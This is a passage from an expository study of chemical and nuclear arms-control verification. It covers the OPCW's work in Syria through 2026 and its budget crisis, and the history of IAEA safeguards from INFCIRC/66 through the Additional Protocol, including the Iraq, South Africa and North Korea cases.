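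The team could therefore show that the declaration was unreliable, but could not find the missing weapons. Although a resolution called for "unfettered" access, inspectors still had to work out where to look, and they needed visas, security and escorts from the government they suspected. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which stopped the full team from visiting for years.

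### The 2018 decision to identify perpetrators

A Fact-Finding Mission, which the Director-General created in 2014, investigated whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but it had no mandate to identify the attackers. From 2015 a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had that mandate. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate in the Security Council, and its work ended in late 2017.

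The Conference of member states took over the task in June 2018, by the vote of 82 to 24 described earlier. Russia objected that the Convention lets the OPCW establish facts, but that only the Security Council may assign responsibility for an attack. It argued that the majority should have amended the treaty to give the organisation this new function. Russia could have blocked such an amendment with its vote alone.

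Supporters of the decision could point to the Conference's broad power to act on compliance and to the Verification Annex, which requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. The new function therefore differed less from the old one than Russia suggested. It still went further, because naming the air force unit that dropped a chemical is more than reporting where the chemical came from. The decision relied on the Conference's general powers to cover the difference.

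The decision created an Investigation and Identification Team but could not make Syria admit it. The investigators first entered the country in February 2025, two months after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. Until then they relied on witnesses, samples, flight records and other evidence available abroad. Even without access, they found reasonable grounds in 2020 to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of breaking the ban on use.

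In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites connected with the 2017 attacks, and to settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote, the first time any member had received that penalty.

In March 2026 the Director-General explained that the decision orders the staff to identify perpetrators only in Syria. It endorses the idea of naming those responsible everywhere, but member states would have to authorise such work elsewhere case by case. A government attacked on its own territory can ask for expert help with its investigation, and Ukraine has been discussing such help with the OPCW.

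### What inspectors found after 2024

After Assad's fall, the new Syrian government invited the OPCW back. By then, the organisation had collected information on more than 100 places that might have had a role in the weapons programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its teams had visited more than 20 places by May 2026, and Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. The government also handed over boxes of documents, which total more than 60,000 pages according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

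In May 2026 inspectors searched several undeclared sites in the northern coastal area and central Syria. They found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta.

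In June, Syria amended its declaration to include another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. Inspectors checked the inventory in August and watched 42 empty aerial bombs being destroyed. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW has said he does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

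At the same Security Council meeting, Russia accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years to put pressure on Damascus. The discoveries are strong evidence against that accusation, because they confirm what the staff had reported since 2014. They also show how much access depended on the Syrian government. The inspectors' legal rights had hardly changed since 2013, but officials now escorted them to the sites and former weapons experts told them what to look for.

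The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, with Russia and the United States both in favour. Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) gives the reason in its title. Under the original suspension, Syria was to regain its rights only after completing every measure the Council had demanded in 2020. In late May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had still completed none of them, but in November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Council to decide in the light of any progress made. Member states had imposed the condition by a simple decision and could relax it in the same way, which would have been harder with a rule in the treaty.

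### The few changes to the text

Member states have changed the Convention's text three times since 1997, each time in the annexes and through the simplified procedure. The 1999 change made it easier to send very small amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, to another country for medical tests. Doctors had needed it quickly, but the original rule required 30 days' notice. The change that took effect in 2005 allowed states that joined late to convert former weapons plants to peaceful use after the original deadline. Libya wanted to turn one of its plants into a medicines factory.

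The third change, in force since June 2020, added four entries to Schedule 1. Two cover families of Novichok agents, one covers a single related chemical, and the last covers a group of nerve agents called carbamates. Only this change extended routine monitoring to new chemicals. None of the three changes gave inspectors access to a new kind of place or shortened the notice they must give.

The schedules still omit some dangerous substances. According to the Director-General, epibatidine is on no schedule, although it is more toxic than VX, which is on Schedule 1. Using epibatidine to kill is illegal anyway, as using Novichoks to kill was before they were listed.

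Most adaptation of the Convention since 1997 has come through decisions that do not change its text. Besides the decision of 2018, the Conference declared in 2021 that police use of aerosols containing drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, is inconsistent with the Convention. In October 2025 the Executive Council allowed Syria to destroy weapons where inspectors find them if they are too dangerous to move. These decisions have let the OPCW respond to new problems but have not extended its right to enter a state against that state's wishes.

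### The budget crisis of November 2026

The OPCW depends on annual contributions from its members to pay for inspectors, travel and laboratories, and many members pay late. In October 2025 it used up its reserve, which covers about five weeks of work at most, and then relied on late payments to operate until the end of the year. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing that year's industry inspections.

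By November 2026 the shortage was worse. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that about €21 million, a quarter of the €83 million annual budget, was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, announced a pause in operational activities in December to review the situation. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that operations could stop from 1 January.

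The pause could interrupt the destruction of munitions in Syria, although member states had decided to fund most of that work separately, through voluntary contributions. In September the American representative told the Security Council that the voluntary fund covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027. A month later, Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

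The Convention gives the other members little leverage over a state that does not pay. Such a state loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The largest contributor can therefore withhold a whole year's payment, enough to stop inspections in other countries, and still vote on the OPCW's budget.

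## Nuclear safeguards before 1991: inspection of declared material

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining either is the hardest part of making one. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Civilian power programmes can use both kinds of plant, so inspectors keep track of the material rather than just looking for forbidden buildings.

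### The Statute of 1957 and the agreements of the 1960s

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article XII gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material or equipment. It sets no notice period or yearly limit, and inspectors do not have to negotiate a perimeter. On paper, these rights go further than those for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

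But the clause covers only the IAEA's own projects and other arrangements in which states ask for safeguards, so a state that joined the IAEA and asked for neither had no duty to admit inspectors. The drafters expected the agency to receive nuclear material from its members and pass it on to countries that needed it, with inspection as a condition. If a recipient broke the rules, the agency could stop helping and take the material back, and the Board of Governors had to report the breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. In practice, suppliers mostly dealt directly with their customers.

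The agency's first detailed rules, from 1961, likewise applied to material and facilities that states voluntarily placed under IAEA safeguards. A fuller set followed in 1965, and the Board extended it in 1966 to reprocessing plants and in 1968 to plants that convert nuclear material or make fuel. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints this fuller set, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66. Its rules bound a state only when it signed an agreement that incorporated them.

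Such an agreement usually covered particular items, such as an imported reactor. Safeguards also followed the material, so if a state irradiated safeguarded fuel, the plutonium that formed in it came under safeguards too. But the same state could build a second reactor beside the first with its own uranium and equipment, and inspectors would have no right to enter it.

The rules could be strict at the sites they covered. The permitted frequency of inspections depended on the amount of nuclear material, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 kilograms enriched to 4 percent count as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. A reactor with 12 effective kilograms could receive at most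 three routine inspections a year. Inspectors had a right of access at all times to reactors with more than 60 effective kilograms and to reprocessing plants with more than 5. Where they had this right, they could also arrive unannounced, as far as effective safeguards required it.

The drafters expected to learn from experience, and required a review of the rules for reprocessing and fuel plants after two years of use. But states with agreements based on earlier rules kept those rules unless all the states involved asked for the new ones.

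### Article III and the committee of 1970

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, changed who had to accept inspection. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities.

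Article III left inspectors' powers to be set by agreements between each state and the IAEA. The first members had 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating and another 18 months to finish. Governments had therefore agreed on the verification obligation before the treaty took effect in March 1970, but still had to negotiate the inspection rights.

The Board of Governors set up a committee, open to every IAEA member, to write a model for these agreements. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) records that the committee met from June 1970 to March 1971 and that the Board approved its text by consensus in April 1971. The text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is usually called INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards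 agreement because it covers all of a state's nuclear material, not just particular items.

West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, had the most to lose from strict inspection. They feared that foreign inspectors would pass on industrial secrets, and that inspections would raise their costs but not those of competitors in the nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Britain had tried to ease the second worry in 1967 by offering to open their own civilian plants to safeguards. West Germany in particular wanted inspectors to measure the flow of material at a few agreed points, with instruments where possible, instead of moving freely around a plant.

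West Germany and Japan also had leverage because they had signed the NPT but not yet ratified it when the committee met. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The treaty would have been worth much less without them, so other governments had good reason to offer inspection terms they could accept. Negotiating inspection rights after the treaty entered into force therefore gave the bargaining advantage to the states that wanted weaker rights.

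The model reflects their concerns throughout. The IAEA must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development, protect commercial secrets and ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state may reject individual inspectors, although the Board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the text as a compromise between governments that disagreed about how intrusive safeguards should be, and say this inevitably left gaps.

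### How material accounting works

Under INFCIRC/153, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them against what is physically there.

The state must submit an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. Full accounting starts once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it does not extend to mines or ore processing.

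The state also gives the IAEA design information for each facility. The agency uses this to divide the facility into "material balance areas", zones where operators can measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves. The state reports each month's changes in the amount of material within 30 days of the month's end. From time to time the operator stops and measures all the material in the area, and the state must report the result within 30 days.

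Inspectors compare this physical inventory with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 400. Its books show 200 kilograms, but the measured inventory is 197. The missing 3 kilograms may have been stolen or diverted, or some plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the missing amount. If the measurements could be wrong by 4 kilograms in either direction, a gap of 3 is not evidence of diversion.

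The stated aim of safeguards under INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The document does not define either term, and the IAEA later set technical values for both. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material still in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

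This method is less effective at large plants. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last measurement, and cameras, which record whether anyone has moved the fuel in a storage pool. Inspectors can also take their own measurements, check the operator's instruments and have duplicate samples analysed.

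For declared material the system worked well. Rosenthal and colleagues found no significant diversion of such material under an NPT safeguards agreement.

### Where inspectors could go, and how often

INFCIRC/153 provides for three types of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, on the initial report | Check the report and later changes | Until strategic points are agreed, any location where the report or a related inspection indicates nuclear material | One week |
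| Ad hoc, on transfers | Check material entering or leaving the country | The location the state has notified | 24 hours |
| Routine | Check the accounts and the material | Agreed strategic points, and the records | 24 hours for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and for sealed stores of either; otherwise one week |
| Special | Follow up a reported loss or inadequate information | Additional locations, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

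The IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, but it must take the operator's schedule into account and, where practicable, tell the state roughly when to expect them.

Strategic points are the places in a facility where inspectors can take the key measurements or install seals and cameras. The model agreement leaves the state and the IAEA to choose these points in "subsidiary arrangements", which they try to bring into force within 90 days of the main agreement and can change later without amending it. This made the system flexible, but the exact reach of a routine inspection depended on a second negotiation with a state already bound by the treaty. An inspector with access to a measuring point in one building had no routine right to enter the building next to it.

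Paragraph 80 of the IAEA model also limits the total amount of routine inspection. It counts in person-days, each being one inspector's access to a facility for up to eight hours, and treats 300 of them as a person-year. For a reactor or a sealed store, the yearly allowance is one sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days. For other plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is:

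maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

Here E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. The allowance for such a plant is at least 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days.

The plutonium fuel plant described above holds 200 kilograms and ships 400 a year, so E is 400. Its inspection allowance is 30 × √400, or 600 person-days a year, enough to keep two inspectors there for 300 days. If the plant quadrupled its throughput to 1,600 kilograms, the allowance would only double to 1,200 person-days. The 450 person-day minimum applies to any such plant with E below 225. Facilities of any type with 5 effective kilograms or less may receive only one routine inspection a year.

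The 1960s rules would have allowed inspectors into that same plant at all times. INFCIRC/153 brought far more facilities under inspection but narrowed what inspectors could routinely do in the most sensitive ones, so adding obligations later does not always strengthen every right.

At many sites, money probably limited inspections more than the ceiling did. In *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study written around 1990, Mullen put the agency's work at roughly 10,000 person-days a year across about 500 facilities and 400 other locations. Even if the facilities had received all of it, they would have averaged 20 person-days each. Some plants needed inspectors continuously, which left less time for the reactors that made up about 70 percent of the facilities.

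States also did not have to tell the IAEA that they were making centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Until 1992, the standard arrangements required them to submit a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a state could nearly finish a secret plant before it broke any rule.

### Did the agreements cover undeclared material?

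For about twenty years inspectors concentrated on declared material and assessed each facility separately. Many people assumed the law required this. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. Lawyers still disagree about whether the inspectors were right.

The agency's lawyers start from the first two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153. In paragraph 1, the state accepts safeguards on "all" nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. If the agency could check only what a state reported, the state could defeat that purpose by leaving material out of its report. The committee had also rejected a proposal to confine inspections to reported material.

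They also find support in later paragraphs. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material "required to be safeguarded", a wider category than declared material. Paragraph 76(a) allows ad hoc inspections wherever an earlier inspection indicates nuclear material is present, and paragraph 73(b) allows special inspections when the state's information is inadequate. Ford (2012), in *"All" materials means all materials*, defends the same reading in a debate over Iran.

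His opponent in that debate, the law professor Daniel Joyner, accuses the other side of picking phrases from the opening articles and disregarding the rest of the agreement, which sets out the procedures the parties accepted (Joyner 2012). Both opening paragraphs do provide for safeguards "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement". Those terms mostly cover accounting for reported material, and paragraph 76(c) gives inspectors on routine inspections access only to strategic points and records. On this view, the IAEA has done its job once it has verified that the state has not diverted its declared material.

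Joyner also argues, in *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014), his reply to a former head of the IAEA's safeguards lawyers, that governments later negotiated the Additional Protocol because they recognised the limits of the agency's authority. He reasons that governments would not have needed a new agreement if inspectors had already had the power to search for undeclared material.

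In February 1995, IAEA staff presented the Board with two possible readings of the agency's powers under existing safeguards agreements, according to the second volume of the negotiating history by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010). Under one, the duty to verify that a state has no undeclared material implies the powers needed to do so. Under the other, the agency may have that duty but can use only the powers an agreement spells out. Egypt preferred the restrictive reading, while Spain thought the purpose of the existing agreements might justify the new measures. The staff advised prudence, because each agreement is a treaty between two parties and the IAEA cannot interpret it alone.

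Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) cites that volume in support of Joyner. It concludes that the Protocol's existence suggests, politically if not legally, that the IAEA could not apply the Protocol's measures without it. But this conclusion concerns particular measures, such as wider declarations and easier access. A state can have a duty to declare everything, and the IAEA a duty to check, even if the agency lacks good tools to do so.

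The wording supports the agency's lawyers on the scope of the duty, because "all" is hard to read as "all that the state chooses to report", especially after the drafters had refused to write that limit into the text. The critics have a better case on access, because the routine procedures gave inspectors almost no way to look for what a state had left out. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) reports that some governments were again challenging the agency's authority to verify the absence of undeclared material.

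### Special inspections: the unused power

INFCIRC/153 gave the IAEA one way to reach an undeclared place, the special inspection under paragraph 73(b). The IAEA may make one when the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections have not given it enough information, and it does not have to show that the state has broken the agreement. An inspection is special if it exceeds the routine allowance or involves places or information outside normal access.

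Paragraph 77, however, requires the agency to consult the state at once, and the agency obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and then to arbitration. Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration continues, if it decides that access is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there has been no diversion. If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the agency is unable to verify the state's compliance, and report the matter to the Security Council.

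The 1960s rules let the IAEA make a special inspection whenever an unforeseen circumstance required immediate action and inform the Board afterwards, but only for items already under safeguards. INFCIRC/153 extended this power to new places but made it slower to use. If a state refuses an inspection, the IAEA's Director General needs a majority of the Board to vote for it, whereas a chemical weapons challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it.

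Before 1991 the IAEA never used a special inspection to enter an undeclared site. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, officials came to see special inspections as confrontational and thought they should be requested only with a compelling case. Inspectors who saw only declared facilities had little chance of finding the evidence for one. The agency first asked the Board to enforce a special inspection in 1993, in North Korea. This was two years after the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors were visiting.

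## Iraq, North Korea and the making of the Additional Protocol

Al Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, housed the three nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared: two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. IAEA inspectors visited the centre under Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium from uranium that they had irradiated without reporting it. They also tested electromagnetic separators, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. Inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings and had never visited them.

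### What ordinary safeguards missed in Iraq

The larger plants were elsewhere. Rosenthal and colleagues list a plant that prepared uranium for enrichment, two electromagnetic enrichment plants, two centrifuge sites and a plant for developing and making weapons. Some were already working by the Gulf War in early 1991, and others were still under construction.

Iraq violated its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it had no duty to report much of the rest of its nuclear programme. The rules did not require full accounting for the more than 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate it produced at Al Qaim, and they did not cover the workshops that made centrifuge rotors or magnet parts. Foreign companies sold Iraq centrifuge components and high-voltage power supplies, and their governments had no duty to report the sales to the IAEA. Iraq did not yet have to submit designs for several large plants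 because they were still too far from receiving nuclear material.

Some governments knew more than the inspectors. At least one had suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the war, and others were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges, but none gave the IAEA evidence pointing to a specific site. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Al Tarmiya would have helped, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that traditional safeguards had "tacitly assumed" that states reported all their material.

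### The access that Resolution 687 imposed

Inspectors discovered the programme because Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare its nuclear weapons material and facilities, hand over material usable in weapons, and admit inspectors to the declared sites and any others that a new UN Special Commission designated. The Council kept its trade embargo in place to enforce these terms.

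In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official who took part recalls how the inspections in Iraq began. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, sent him to New York while diplomats were drafting the resolution, to make sure the agency kept control of the nuclear inspections. Blix's team started with three people. The Special Commission, which had promised transport and other support, had only three or four, but it found an aircraft. The first inspectors entered Iraq in mid-May.

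Under Resolution 687, inspectors could go to any designated place, not just the agreed strategic points. But they still had to work out where to look, as the OPCW's inspectors later did in Syria. Governments that had kept their intelligence to themselves now shared it. They told the first team about Al Tarmiya, and directed the second to hidden enrichment equipment and the sixth to documents on the weapons programme.

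The inspectors also used swipe sampling, which only intelligence services had used before. They wiped surfaces with cloth and sent the dust to laboratories that could analyse single particles. Enrichment and plutonium separation leave particles that have a distinctive mix of isotopes and are hard to remove from a building.

The Council had imposed this access only on Iraq, after its defeat, so the IAEA gained no new rights in other countries. But other governments saw what inspectors could find with better access and information.

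### South Africa: checking a first inventory

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and concluded a safeguards agreement in September. It had run uranium enrichment plants outside safeguards for years, and many governments assumed that it had built weapons. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all members sit, asked Blix to verify that the country's first declaration was complete.

When a state first declares its nuclear material, inspectors have no earlier balance to compare the inventory with. They can confirm that the listed material exists, but they must reconstruct what the state's plants produced in earlier years to find out whether anything is missing. South Africa let a team of senior inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples.

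South Africa's initial report did not mention a weapons programme. The country arguably had no duty to disclose one if it no longer had weapons or undeclared material. But inspectors found a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. They also investigated an abandoned laboratory for nuclear experiments just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site. Their questions about these places and about discrepancies in the inventory contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

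Inspectors, now joined by weapons experts, interviewed former managers and workers and found no indication that the inventory was incomplete. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the agency learned from the case what it needed in order to check completeness. But the government had already given up its weapons and wanted the inspectors to succeed.

### North Korea: samples, satellite images and a refusal

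North Korea too had carried out nuclear activities outside safeguards before its safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. At Yongbyon it declared a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large reprocessing plant. Officials said they had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium there from damaged fuel in a single operation.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped the sealed boxes in which technicians had handled it. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when someone last purified the plutonium. The results suggested that North Korea had purified plutonium several times. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full reactor core of fuel in 1989 and reprocessed it.

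Waste from the plant could show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures nearby that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea refused access and said they were military facilities unconnected to the plant. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The agency had carried out only one before, in Romania, where a new government had asked it to investigate the previous government's activities.

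Rosenthal and colleagues write that members of the Board of Governors were "stunned to silence" when IAEA staff showed them the satellite images. The Board then demanded access without delay under paragraph 18. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which any member may do on three months' notice. The Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

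The Council called on North Korea to comply but could not force it to. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, the two countries agreed on a freeze of the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision and postponed the full accounting of past plutonium production.

The IAEA had therefore detected North Korea's false declaration under an ordinary safeguards agreement, partly because the suspect buildings stood close to declared ones. But when North Korea refused a special inspection, the agency could only refer the matter to governments, and new rules on where inspectors may go would not have changed that.

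### What the Board changed in 1992 and 1993

The IAEA's staff began with measures they thought existing agreements already allowed. In November 1991 they asked the Board to endorse special inspections and earlier notice of new facilities.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to make special inspections, including at undeclared places, but added that it expected them only "on rare occasions". Germany and Belgium were disappointed that the decision left out a passage on using intelligence from member states. A year later the Board nevertheless accepted the American satellite images of Yongbyon, so in practice the agency could use such intelligence.

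The Board also called on states to tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. States were to complete the design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Some governments complained that early designs were too vague or too costly to report, and Argentina and Brazil suggested supplying the information in stages. The change took only three months from proposal to approval, though each state still had to adapt its subsidiary arrangements.

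A proposal on trade fared worse. In January 1992 the staff suggested that states report their production of and trade in nuclear material, and their trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors would then check that imported equipment had reached its declared destination and was still being used as declared. Canada, Russia, the United States and China questioned the cost or value of such checks. In February 1993 the Board accepted a voluntary scheme that gave inspectors no new access. It covered trade in nuclear material and exports of equipment, but not production or equipment imports.

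The same month, Blix suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had just signed. He listed access to more places and records, easier sampling, automatic approval of inspectors and multiple-entry visas. In April an advisory group of safeguards experts recommended using the Convention's rules on challenge inspections, including managed access, as a model for investigating suspected undeclared sites. India replied that the Convention was still new, and Algeria and Mexico thought it too different from nuclear safeguards. The Additional Protocol later included versions of several of these ideas. Nuclear negotiators could therefore draw on a text that chemical weapons negotiators had completed in advance.

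### Programme 93+2

The advisory group had also recommended environmental sampling and wider use of published information. In December 1993 the Board welcomed a study of the technical, legal and financial consequences of the group's recommendations. The study was called Programme 93+2 because it began in 1993 and was due to produce proposals in about two years. The staff tested environmental sampling in 12 countries and concluded that it could reveal undeclared activity at or near a nuclear site. They did not conclude that it could do so over longer distances.

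In March 1995 the Board decided that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. It did not settle whether existing agreements gave inspectors enough power to do this. That May the staff largely avoided the legal argument described earlier by dividing their proposals into two parts.

**Part 1** contained measures the agency could take under existing agreements. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) lists voluntary reporting, analysis of open sources, and environmental sampling and remote monitoring at sites declared to hold nuclear material. In June 1995 the Board took note of Blix's plan to begin using these measures and urged states to cooperate.

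Part 2 contained measures that needed each state's consent, such as wider declarations and access to buildings outside the agreed strategic points. The staff told the Board that a state could allow these measures voluntarily but withdraw its permission at any time. The staff therefore wanted a binding agreement with each state.

The proposals shrank as governments commented on them. A February 1995 version would have required states to describe commercial, industrial and military premises near nuclear sites. The May version dropped this requirement and a reference to university research. Brazil pointed out that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. The staff replied that they did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that such assurances can discourage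 inspectors from using a right later, as happened with special inspections.

### The negotiation of 1996 and 1997

In June 1996 the Board debated a complete draft for twelve hours over two days. After five years of discussion, the United States wanted to adopt it. Most other governments wanted to negotiate the wording, and on 14 June, according to an IAEA report, the Board set up a drafting committee open to all members. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) says the committee worked quickly because it started with a nearly complete draft.

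As in 1970, Germany and Japan were among the countries that would face much of the extra inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states had less at stake at home and mostly favoured strict rules. Many developing countries feared that inspections would take money from the IAEA's technical assistance. According to a paper by Oliver Meier, which Rosenthal and colleagues cite, Germany resisted until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

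The committee disagreed mainly over what would justify inspectors using their new access. Japan and Brazil wanted to limit it to resolving problems with a state's declaration. Australia, Sweden and others thought this would defeat the purpose of the reform, especially at nuclear sites like Al Tuwaitha. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at such sites, but warned that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could not also pursue undeclared ones. In January 1997 the chairman combined his own text with a German proposal. Under the result, inspectors could selectively visit places with nuclear material without prior suspicion, but elsewhere they would need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.

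Another dispute concerned private industry. Governments already regulated the handling of nuclear material, but many had no power to demand information from a company whose research used none. Belgium and Germany proposed making the duty to report subject to national law. The staff objected that a state could then neutralise the Protocol by passing a law. The final text makes reporting mandatory for research that the government funds, authorises or controls. For specified private research, such as work on enrichment, a state must make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information.

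In 1995 the staff proposed inspections without any warning, including at undeclared places. The European Union asked for 24 hours' notice in every case, and the committee agreed to this except at nuclear sites that inspectors were already visiting.

Non-nuclear-weapon states also wanted the five nuclear powers to accept some of the burden. When the Board approved the model on 15 May 1997 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol*, 1997), each of the five announced what it would accept. The United States offered everything except information and places of direct importance to its national security. France and Britain offered measures, including access, for activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China made similar offers without access. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus without these commitments. The commitments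 added little to verification in practice, since the five were allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway.

### What the Additional Protocol requires

Article 2 widens the declaration from nuclear material to the industry around it. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, and its manufacture of listed equipment such as centrifuge components. It must also report nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, exports of listed equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to declare the concentrate plant at Al Qaim, the centrifuge workshops and all the buildings at Al Tuwaitha. If it had left out any of these places and inspectors had learned of it, the omission would have been evidence of a violation.

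**Articles 4 and 5** create complementary access, the short-notice visits that go beyond ordinary inspections. The conditions depend on the place:

| Place | Purpose of the visit | If the state says it cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site; mines and other declared places with nuclear material | Check, selectively, that there is no undeclared material or activity | The Protocol allows no substitute |
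| Closed nuclear facilities that the state has declared decommissioned | Confirm that they remain out of use | The Protocol allows no substitute |
| Declared factories and research centres without nuclear material | Resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | Resolve a question or inconsistency by taking environmental samples | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent places or by other means |

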